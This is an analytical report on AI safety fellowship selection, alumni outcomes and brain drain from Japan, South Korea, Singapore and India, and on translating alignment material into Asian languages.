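About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18. MATS's unsigned analysis *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes the selection process. A language model filtered out applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest. In the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems, roughly the top 600 could apply to particular mentors, who then ranked the people they wanted.

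The grade for the empirical track was

score = 0.50 × *R* + 0.35 × *T* + 0.15 × *S*

where *R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical skills and *S* for soft skills. MATS multiplied *R* by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' research, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant.

This multiplier makes a first safety project valuable. Two hypothetical applicants would each score 3 for everything, on an invented scale, before the multiplier. One has done a small project in the area she is applying to, so her total is 3. The other has done equally good research on crop diseases in Hyderabad, which MATS would presumably treat as distant. Her research counts as 1.8, so her total is 0.9 + 1.05 + 0.45 = 2.4. She would need a technical score of 4.7 instead of 3 to match the first applicant.

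The rule is reasonable for a programme that lasts only 12 weeks, but it favours people who live where they can do a first safety project. A local course that ends with a project, such as TARA's, could give an applicant in Hyderabad or Tokyo that experience.

Training with a mentor can also outweigh the score. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, had trained 23 of the applicants and ran his own selection process. Fourteen of them missed the general threshold, but mentors still ranked eight of those. Mentors ranked none of the 892 other applicants who missed the threshold and had no special route. The comparison shows how much it helps to have a way around the score, but it doesn't show that Nanda's trainees were better, because mentors hardly considered most of the 892.

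MATS also let in 14 people because of outstanding results on a coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had got through in the normal way. The sample is small, but it is some evidence for selecting people by coding test. This could suit applicants from Asia, since a good programmer in Seoul can take a test without knowing anyone in Berkeley.

Written applications may suit them less well. MATS used a language model to grade applicants, but it forbids them to write any part of the application with one unless a form explicitly allows it, and it may disqualify people who do. Someone in Osaka might therefore hesitate to use a language model even to correct her English.

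The British programmes rely more on interviews and tasks. Pivotal accepts around 3% of applicants, after a video interview, a work task from the chosen mentor and a personal interview. LASR Labs uses a skills assessment and an interview. For its winter 2026 round, ERA asked for short essays and held two interviews, according to After School Africa's *ERA:AI Fellowship*.

### Whose research question?

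MATS organises its places into streams, each built around a research agenda led by one or more mentors. Applicants rank the streams, mentors rank the applicants, and MATS combines the rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. Fellows usually work out the details of their project with their mentor in the first few weeks, after they have chosen the agenda.

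Yuki, the invented engineer from Osaka, might want to find out why safety training works less well in Japanese than in English. If no mentor works on languages, she can apply to a stream on something else and hope to bring Japanese into it, or not apply. A good mentor might agree to test a method on Japanese text as well, but the research question would still be about the method.

Pivotal used to select fellows and then find them mentors. Under its "mentor-first approach" (Pivotal, 2025), applicants now apply to particular mentors, who have thought about which projects would be most useful. Pivotal tells applicants that a strong match with a mentor can often matter more than their overall background.

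At LASR Labs, participants spend the first week criticising a handful of project ideas, then state their preferences and join a team of three or four. The team has 12 weeks to write a paper. The first week gives participants practice in judging research questions, though they choose from a list written by others.

ERA leaves more room for a fellow's own question because it accepts people before matching them with mentors. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* says that fellows get "significant scope to take ownership" of a research problem. ERA is probably the best fit of the four for someone who already has a question about Indian law or Korean companies, as long as it can find a mentor who knows enough about the subject.

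Working on a mentor's question is a reasonable way to learn. Beginners often pick problems that are too large or that someone solved two years earlier, and a mentor can prevent this. But it also makes it harder to start a local research agenda later. When a fellow goes home, her code, co-authors and first paper are all tied to her mentor's line of research, so the easiest next project is another one in the same line. She would probably need a year or two of secure income before she could risk starting her own.

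### From a reference to a job

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they wanted to hire. They had plenty of promising junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. They couldn't risk a bad hire, so they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, and less on qualifications, interviews or even publications.

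The interviewees found ordinary academic references of little use, since in their experience every professor calls the students brilliant. They wanted an assessment from an AI safety researcher whose standards they knew. A student at IIT Madras may have an excellent reference from an excellent professor and still lack the kind of assessment that would get her hired in San Francisco. This gives her a reason to go to Berkeley, where she could get one, even if she could learn just as much in Chennai.

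The interviews covered mostly technical organisations, and MATS describes the result as a summary of impressions. MATS also has an interest in the finding, because fellowships provide this kind of reference. Its 2025 alumni survey gives the finding some support. Of the 123 respondents, 32 attributed the programme's effect on them to better skills, 30 to a stronger CV, 24 to professional connections and 21 to a reference from their mentor.

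References also matter for admission. MATS sends its own questions to applicants' referees, and Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it later accepts. Groups with many former fellows know whom to recommend and what kind of applicant the programmes accept, so these practices probably help applicants from Cambridge more than those from Daegu.

Mentors have their own reasons to take part. *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, Ryan Kidd's 2024 slides for the Japanese alignment network ALIGN, lists research assistants and a "hiring pipeline" among the things mentors need. A mentor who spends three months with a fellow has time to assess a possible employee, and LASR Labs reports that many of its alumni have continued to work with their supervisors. If nearly all the mentors work in California and Britain, many of the resulting jobs will be there too, whether or not anyone intends to recruit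 people away from Asia.

The interviewees suggested that fellows should leave with a structured assessment of their judgement, speed, communication and independence. A fellow returning to Singapore could show it to employers there. Supervisors at KAIST or NUS could fill in the same form, and hiring managers abroad might learn to trust their assessments after a few good hires. Both changes would reduce the need to spend three months in a hub just to meet the right referee.

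### What the programmes publish about their alumni

The programmes' employment figures are high, but they publish very little information about how they calculated them.

| Source | Latest result | People counted | Response rate | Home country and present location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security | Not given | Not given | About half of fellows are international |
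| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Pivotal | A list of employers, with no percentage | 129 alumni in total | Not applicable | Not given |
| ERA | 27 named examples, with no percentage | More than 200 fellows in total | Not applicable | Not given |

MATS gave an earlier figure of 80% for alumni who had graduated before 2025. The newer figure of 75% includes the 2025 graduates, some of whom may still be looking for work, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the programme is getting worse.

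In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, utilistrutil (2024) reported that 78% of respondents worked on alignment or control. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni from the first four MATS programmes, so about 56 of roughly 156 alumni were reported to be working in the field. The true share was 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing so, and 90% if all of them were. It probably lies well inside that range, but these data don't support a much narrower estimate.

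The 2025 survey is harder to use. If MATS sent it to all of its roughly 450 alumni at the time, about 27% replied. The unsigned analysis of the results also contradicts itself. According to its commentary, 50% to 80% or more of respondents were at AI safety organisations, but the figures for each cohort add up to about 95%. In the same figures, about 81% were at frontier AI companies, so either many people belong to both groups or a column is mislabelled.

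*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an independent analysis of 647 LinkedIn profiles of fellows and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, Pivotal and ERA, estimates that about 80% of alumni are in AI safety, which is similar to the programmes' own results. The analyst thought the profiles covered a third to a half of all alumni and called the result "directional" because some classifications were quick personal judgements. People who have left the field may also be less likely to mention a safety fellowship on their profiles. In a later comment, the analyst estimated that around 30 of the fellows worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams.

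None of this shows where people from Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India end up. The closest thing to a national breakdown is MATS's statement that about half of its fellows are international. If that held for all 631 alumni, about 315 would be international, but most of those could be British, Canadian or Australian. The published data don't show whether these fellowships mainly train researchers who return to the four countries or mainly recruit them for the West.

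MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers applicants' education and whether they are still students, and mentions a separate analysis of gender and race. Adding home country would take little extra work if the application form asks for it. MATS could combine countries with only a few alumni to protect people's privacy.

The LinkedIn dataset may offer a faster answer, because profiles often show where someone studied and where they live now. The analyst shares the data with researchers on request, so a researcher could pick out every fellow with a first degree from one of the four countries and record their current city and employer. A first degree is an imperfect but useful guide to where a person comes from. The employer's city would need a separate column, because someone in Bengaluru may work for a company in London.

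ERA's list of 27 alumni and their employers isn't enough to show where its alumni go. The employers include the UK AI Security Institute, the American think tank RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain, and none has its headquarters in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India. But ERA chose these people as successful examples of work on frontier AI, and some may work remotely. The list is also partly out of date, since it gives GovAI as the employer of Claire Dennis, who now works at Microsoft according to ERA's profile of her.

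### Impact Academy's placements and the Bangalore pilot

Impact Academy, which runs fellowships for people around the world, tried a more direct route into employment. In a call for applications that closed at the end of 2024, it offered to place scientists and engineers with AI safety organisations for three to six months.

The partners it named were FAR.AI, Conjecture, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Each fellow would agree a start date with a partner, then work there in person. Impact Academy would pay a salary, living expenses and research costs, and provide coaching and a basic grounding in AI safety. It promised "reliable opportunities" for fellows who did well to stay with the partner full-time.

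A placement removes the gap between the end of a fellowship and the start of a job. The host sees how the fellow works in its own team for up to six months. Hiring managers told MATS that they wanted to assess candidates for longer and in realistic settings, because three-month fellowship projects often don't show who can work without close supervision. A placement is probably the safest way into the field for the fellow. But it does little for research in the fellow's home country, because all the hosts named in the call were Californian or British, and they would provide the research question, the mentor and the likely job. FAR.AI's new office in Singapore could now take fellows on similar terms, so that they wouldn't have to leave Asia.

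Axiom Futures, an organisation based in India and incubated by Impact Academy, aimed in 2024–25 to find the country's best technical talent and help them contribute to AI safety through their careers. It didn't specify that those careers should be in India. Alongside its online careers course, it ran a pilot fellowship that began in June 2024. Students and professionals spent two months in Bangalore working full-time on an alignment project, with a stipend, housing, an office and mentors from AI safety organisations. Axiom also paid for them to spend a week in London.

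The pilot reversed the usual order by having fellows do their research in India, alongside people they could keep meeting, before they went to London for a week to make contacts. A week is long enough to meet a dozen possible employers but too short to settle in. Fellows could continue in Bangalore if the contacts led to remote mentoring or a grant, but if they led to job offers, the visit served as a recruitment trip.

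It isn't clear which of these happened. Neither Impact Academy's call nor Axiom's description of the pilot includes the funder's name or the number of fellows, and both were written too early to include results. Because the two programmes differ, a funder could learn from following up everyone who took part in the pilot and everyone Impact Academy placed from India, and comparing how many in each group were still doing safety research in India two years later. The groups would be small and not strictly comparable, but enough time has passed since the pilot to do this now.

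### Some routes people have taken

The cases below illustrate routes between Asia and the hubs, but they can't show how common each route is. Two of the people may never have held one of these fellowships. ERA's list doesn't give home countries, and guessing them from names would produce mistakes.

Taufeeque, an engineer, graduated in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay in 2022. By the time of the Bangalore pilot, he had a paid post as an alignment research engineer at FAR.AI, a Californian nonprofit, and was also a research manager at Axiom Futures, where he helped train newcomers in India. Someone who counted only employers would have considered him a loss to India despite his work there.

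In Singapore, the plan for the RECAP camp relied on ARENA and MATS alumni to teach. Aditya Mehta worked on a question about Singapore as an ERA fellow in Britain.

The professor who directs KAIST's centre for explainable AI went home to South Korea after training and working in the United States. But Koskinen knows of MATS and ARENA graduates in Japan who left the field because they couldn't find funding.

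In the cases where training abroad helped a country, someone there had a job or project ready for the person who had trained. A Korean university had a post for the professor, and Singapore's institute was already paying the camp's director. Japan's graduates had no comparable employer. These cases fit Koskinen's account better than the idea that people who train abroad simply prefer to live there, but they are too few to prove that jobs made the difference.

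### Do fellowships drain local groups?

Fellowships in the Bay Area and London drain talent from Asian AI safety communities only if alumni leave their home countries, would otherwise have done safety work there, and send little back.

It is plausible that alumni leave Asia, but nobody has measured how many do. The employers the programmes advertise are nearly all in the West, and MATS encourages fellows to spend their extensions in a hub. Even a temporary absence can harm a small group, because the person most likely to win a place is often the one who organises the seminars. A volunteer group with six board members might have nobody to replace her for three months, let alone 15. However, MATS accepts some remote fellows, Pivotal's core programme lasts only nine weeks, and some alumni who work for Western employers may live in Asia.

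Whether the fellows would have done safety work at home depends on the country. In Japan, where the groups outside government have the equivalent of 2.5 paid full-time posts, most would probably have had to work without pay or do something else. South Korea and Singapore have state institutes and universities that hire researchers, so a fellow from Seoul is more likely to have had the option of safety work at home. India has posts at places such as CeRAI, but very few for the number of engineers who might want them.

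In the LinkedIn analysis, only 12.4% of the fellows had done another AI safety fellowship before. Some of the others may still have been active in a local reading group or doing safety research at a university.

A simple count shows how much the local job market matters. Take ten fellows from one country, of whom six settle abroad and four return. Each of the six spends two hours a week advising people at home, which is 5% of a 40-hour week. The change in the number of full-time researchers in the country is

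change = returners who find safety work + advice from abroad − people who would have done safety work at home anyway

| Invented example | Few local posts | Many local posts |
|---|---|---|
| Returners who find safety work | 1 | 4 |
| Advice from the six abroad | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Would have done safety work at home anyway | 1 | 6 |
| Change in full-time researchers | +0.3 | −1.7 |

A country with few local posts loses almost no researchers to the fellowship, because nearly all these people would otherwise have left the field, while a country with many loses the equivalent of 1.7 researchers. The argument that fellowships drain talent is therefore weakest for Japan, where groups complain most about a lack of support, and stronger for South Korea and Singapore. The count doesn't measure quality, though, and four people who return knowing how to run a project might achieve more than six who never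 had a good mentor.

The evidence of what alumni contribute to their home countries consists of isolated examples, such as Taufeeque's role at Axiom and the plan for RECAP. Anyone can read their papers, but students also need supervision. In the example with many local posts, the six people abroad would each have to give about 13 hours a week to offset the loss, which hardly anyone with a full-time job could do for long. But one of them might go home and start an organisation that employs five others, which would make up for the loss many times over.

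MATS introduced a track in autumn 2026 for people who want to start organisations or build the field. An applicant from Seoul or Bengaluru could use it to plan a local research group, with a stipend and an experienced adviser. She would still need funding for the group afterwards. Funders who worry that fellows will stay abroad could offer that money in advance, on condition that she starts the group at home.

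Visa rules will force some fellows who would like to stay abroad to go home. MATS arranges J-1 exchange visas for fellows who go to Berkeley, but American law requires some J-1 holders to spend two years in their home country before they can get certain work visas or permanent residence. LASR Labs helps participants get British visas under an exchange scheme for temporary stays, so they need a different visa to take a permanent job in Britain.

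Other people never leave their home countries. A listing for the *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* position presents London as a fallback for people who can't get an American visa. But MATS offers no visa support for London, so this mainly helps people who already have the right to work in Britain or can arrange it themselves. An Indian applicant who can't get a J-1 visa may have to take part remotely, if the mentor allows it.

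Fellows who have to return home are little help to a country that has no research work for them. A Japanese fellow whose visa runs out may go back to her old job at a software company, and then Japan and Berkeley both lose a researcher. A remote extension could prevent this for up to a year. If a Japanese employer or funder knew from the start when the extension would end, it would have that year to find her a post.

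## Translating alignment material into Japanese, Korean and Indian languages

People who win fellowships in Berkeley or London can already work in English, as can most technical researchers in Asia, but officials, journalists and the public often can't. Translations can therefore reach people whom the courses and fellowships miss, including some who make AI policy. They may also help with recruitment, since Koskinen reports that a shortage of English-speaking student groups hampers TARA's course in Tokyo.

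### What exists in each language

The best-documented translation is the Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to reduce them. The British government commissioned the report, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. According to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026), the state institute's experts translated the 2025 edition, taking particular care to keep terms consistent. They also added examples of Korean law, policy and technology from members of the institute's consortium.

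The Korean version came out on 4 March 2026, 13 months after the English original of 29 January 2025 and a month after the second English edition. According to KDI, the institute's director, Myuhng-Joo Kim, said in May that a Korean version of the second edition was in preparation, with 26 Korean cases.

The UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) offers the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. These five languages and English are the official languages of the United Nations, which probably explains why Japanese, Korean and Hindi are missing. India and Japan have nominees on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report (2026), but the panel's job is to give technical feedback.

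Books usually reach other languages through commercial publishers, which buy the foreign rights and arrange the translation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues for a general audience that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Before the English edition appeared, the book was due to come out in eight other languages, including Korean and Vietnamese but not Japanese or Hindi. Publishers in some countries prefer to see how the English edition does first.

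The book also has an online supplement, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, expected to be 150,000 to 300,000 words long. MIRI had to find translators for it and offered to pay professionals. At an illustrative 10 cents a word, each language would cost $15,000 to $30,000. The higher figure is half of Koskinen's estimate of the cost of employing a researcher in Japan for a year. A publisher can recover its costs from sales, but a free website has to rely on donors or volunteers.

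Volunteers do most of this work in Japan. In June 2024 Takahashi announced that the alignment network ALIGN would launch an introductory course the following month, the first on alignment in Japanese.

| Language | Material | Date | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | ALIGN's introductory course | Planned for July 2024 | Mainly volunteers, with their time |
| Korean | International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | March 2026 | Korean government |
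| Korean | International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | In preparation in May 2026 | Korean government |
| Korean | Guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2026 | Korean government |
| Korean | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Planned in 2025 | Commercial publisher |
| Korean | Online supplement to the book | Planned in 2025 | MIRI |
| Hindi | None among the official summaries of the 2025 report | n/a | n/a |

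The table is incomplete because volunteers' translations of essays and course readings are hard to trace. A Western nonprofit pays for only one of the items listed, while Korea's government is paying for three. Foreigners wrote the original texts of those three, but the Korean government's staff choose the wording and the local examples.

### Two difficult words

"Safety" and "alignment" are ordinary English words with special meanings in this field. Translating them with ordinary local words risks misleading readers, while spelling out the English words in local script shows that they are technical terms but doesn't explain them.

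The table compares official wording from Japan and Korea with slides by Hayashi (2025), a director of ALIGN.

| Where the term appears | Term | Literal meaning | What a newcomer may think of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of Japan's institute | AIセーフティ (*sēfuti*) | The English word "safety" | A specialist subject from abroad |
| Japan AISI on the Hiroshima AI Process | 安全・安心 (*anzen, anshin*) | Safety and peace of mind | Products that people can trust |
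| Hayashi | AI安全性 (*anzensei*) | The property of being safe | Something engineers can test |
| Name of Korea's institute | 안전 (*anjeon*) | Safety | Road safety or food safety |
| Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) | 안전·보안 (*anjeon, boan*) | Safety and security | Two separate duties |

Institutions can use the Japanese loanword AIセーフティ ("AI safety") to mean almost anything they want. *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* ("Securing the Competitiveness of Japan's AI Industry and AI Safety"), by economy ministry official Tsuruoka (2025), begins with Japan's ¥6.7 trillion digital deficit, the gap between what the country pays foreigners for digital services and what it earns from them. A reader who first met the term there could easily conclude that AI safety is a branch of industrial policy. The everyday word 安全 would at least suggest protection from harm.

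"Alignment" is harder to translate. One of Hayashi's headings ends アライメント研究は貢献可能, or "alignment research can contribute". A reader who knows アライメント (*araimento*) only as the garage term for adjusting a car's wheels would understand only that research on some kind of adjustment is useful.

A translator could replace "alignment" with an explanation, such as "making AI do what its developers intend". Takahashi quotes a similar definition from the British government, but also quotes the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan, who says an aligned system acts in people's collective interests. These definitions conflict whenever a developer wants something that would harm the public. A translator who explains the term has to choose one or mention both. Using the transliteration アライメント avoids that choice, but doesn't show readers that the definitions differ.

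Korean writers often translate "alignment" as 정렬 (*jeongnyeol*), an existing Korean word for lining things up. Programmers also use it for sorting a list, so an engineer may quickly assume the wrong meaning. Korea AISI doesn't mention in its announcement which word it chose for "alignment" in the report.

Translators also need to be consistent with "security", because Korean has two words for it. 보안 (*boan*) refers to protecting systems and information, and 안보 (*anbo*) to national security. If a translator switched between them, a passage about keeping hackers away from a model might seem to be about defence policy.

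### What Japanese officials can read

Takahashi provides some support for Koskinen's claim that willing decision-makers lack material in Japanese. Takahashi wrote in 2024 that discussion in Japan had concentrated on immediate risks such as bias, copyright and fake news. Japan paid relatively little attention to long-term dangers and had no alignment course in Japanese. Takahashi leads a different group from Koskinen's, but both are campaigning for more attention to the subject.

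However, Japan AISI, the state institute, publishes a lot in Japanese. Its *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）* lists guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI. In October 2025 the institute also investigated specific threats that AI systems may pose to society, according to its *「AIセーフティに関する具体的な影響の調査報告書」の公開* (2025).

An official who wants to know how to test a chatbot has plenty to read. Koskinen is more likely to be right about loss of control and other extreme risks. Nobody seems to have asked Japanese officials what they have read or would like to read. Interviewing a dozen of them would cost much less than translating a book, and would help a funder choose which book to translate.

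### India

English is used much more widely in India. Engineering colleges teach mostly in English, and the country's AI safety groups advertise their courses in it. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, commented in English on the 2026 International AI Safety Report in a release from the Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). He tied safety to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data.

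Translating alignment papers for students at IIT Madras would therefore achieve little. Translations are more likely to help state officials, reporters on regional newspapers and people who use AI in Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. But a Hindi edition is of little use to someone who reads only Tamil, and India's constitution lists 22 languages. At 10 cents a word, translating a 20,000-word summary into all 22 would cost $44,000 and translating MIRI's supplement would cost $330,000 to $660,000, so a funder would do better to start with something short.

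Safety research in Indian languages also needs translators, because tests written in English can't show whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Telugu. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes an exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, in which experts translated or checked test questions in ten languages, including only one Indian language, Telugu. The exercise required more than 6,000 newly translated prompts.

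The experts acknowledged that their translations were partly subjective, which can distort the results. For example, an English prompt might ask how to break into a house, while the Telugu version sounds like a question from someone who has lost their keys. If the model refuses the English prompt but answers the Telugu one, its safeguards may be weaker in Telugu, or the translator may have made the question seem harmless. A second translator could help tell which by translating the Telugu back into English without seeing the original.

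### Has machine translation made this unnecessary?

An official in Lucknow can now paste a report into a chatbot and get a readable Hindi version within minutes for free. The 2026 report's lead writer said AI translates remarkably well, speaking at the Seoul event where Kim announced the Korean edition.

Machine translation already helps people take part in discussions. *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?* (2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, invited answers in Japanese and English. The person who asked it wasn't fluent in English and later used DeepL, a translation program, to reply. Machine translation is also faster than official translation. A Korean official who wanted to read the 2025 report that spring could have used a machine translation a year before the official one came out.

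MIRI allowed professional translators to use language models for its supplement, but it wouldn't accept a purely machine-made translation because it couldn't check whether it agreed with the result. It wanted several skilled people to read both the original and the translation.

Checking a translation is cheaper than translating from scratch. If a reviser earns $40 an hour and checks 1,000 words an hour, the supplement would cost $6,000 to $12,000 per language instead of $15,000 to $30,000. A second reviser would double that cost and remove most of the saving.

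Korea AISI's guide to the European code of practice explains to Korean companies which chapters apply to them. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the one on safety and security applies only to providers whose models carry systemic risks. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that ignore it may find compliance harder to prove. The guide also prints English terms beside Korean ones, such as 약정 (commitment) and 이행조치 (measure), so readers can find the same passage in the original.

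An official text is also easier to cite. A Korean ministry can refer to a page of the institute's edition and expect everyone to find the same words, whereas two officials who ask a chatbot for a translation may get different ones. The institute's 26 local cases could make the next edition more useful to readers who wonder how the material relates to Korea.

Publishing a report doesn't guarantee that people will read it. A recent copy of the web page announcing the Korean report shows 1,605 views, and some of those visitors may never have opened the report. Machine translation has weakened the case for paying someone to translate forum essays word for word. A small grant in Japan would be better spent on agreeing a list of terms, having a person check the most important texts, and paying someone to take them to officials.

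### Questions that began in Asia

A translation, however good, covers only the questions the original author asked. In *AI Alignment as Legal Science*, Okamoto asks a different question, which is what alignment would look like as a branch of law. Okamoto works at a Japanese law and patent firm and wrote the paper in Japanese, with an English abstract.

Okamoto reasons that natural science is neutral about values, but alignment involves deciding which values an AI system should follow, so scientists and engineers need help from philosophers, sociologists and lawyers. Japanese legal scholars had not treated alignment as part of their subject, and Okamoto argues they should. The paper also discusses a "data income" system for collecting the data this research would need.

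Methods for detecting deception can stay the same whichever values someone else chooses. The technical work is harder to separate from the choice of values when developers train a model to handle requests on which people disagree, because they have to decide whose view prevails. People have long used law to settle such conflicts. Neither ARENA's curriculum nor BlueDot's technical course has a unit on this, though scholars writing in English may have reached the same question separately.

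ALIGN also takes a broader view of alignment than most imported technical courses, which concentrate on single systems. It looks at society as a whole, including how people and many AI systems could live together, which remains a question even if each system does what its own developer wants. Takahashi applies this view to both current and future AI.

Korea's AI Safety Institute (AISI) writes its own analysis as well as translating. *다섯 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026), the fifth in its series of forecasts, maps which terms were most central in news reports from May to July 2026. The institute used three measures: how strongly a term is connected to others, whether those others are well connected themselves, and how often the term links topics that are otherwise far apart. State AI safety institutes ranked first on all three and Anthropic second. The institute warns that the ranking reflects its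 own interests and the news it monitors. Experts then used the results to write scenarios about policy, industry and geopolitics, so Korean officials have forecasts that start from events their own institute considers important.

Western researchers need translators to follow such work. The English version of Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) advises readers to consult the original text for accuracy, but researchers who can't read Japanese can't do this on their own.
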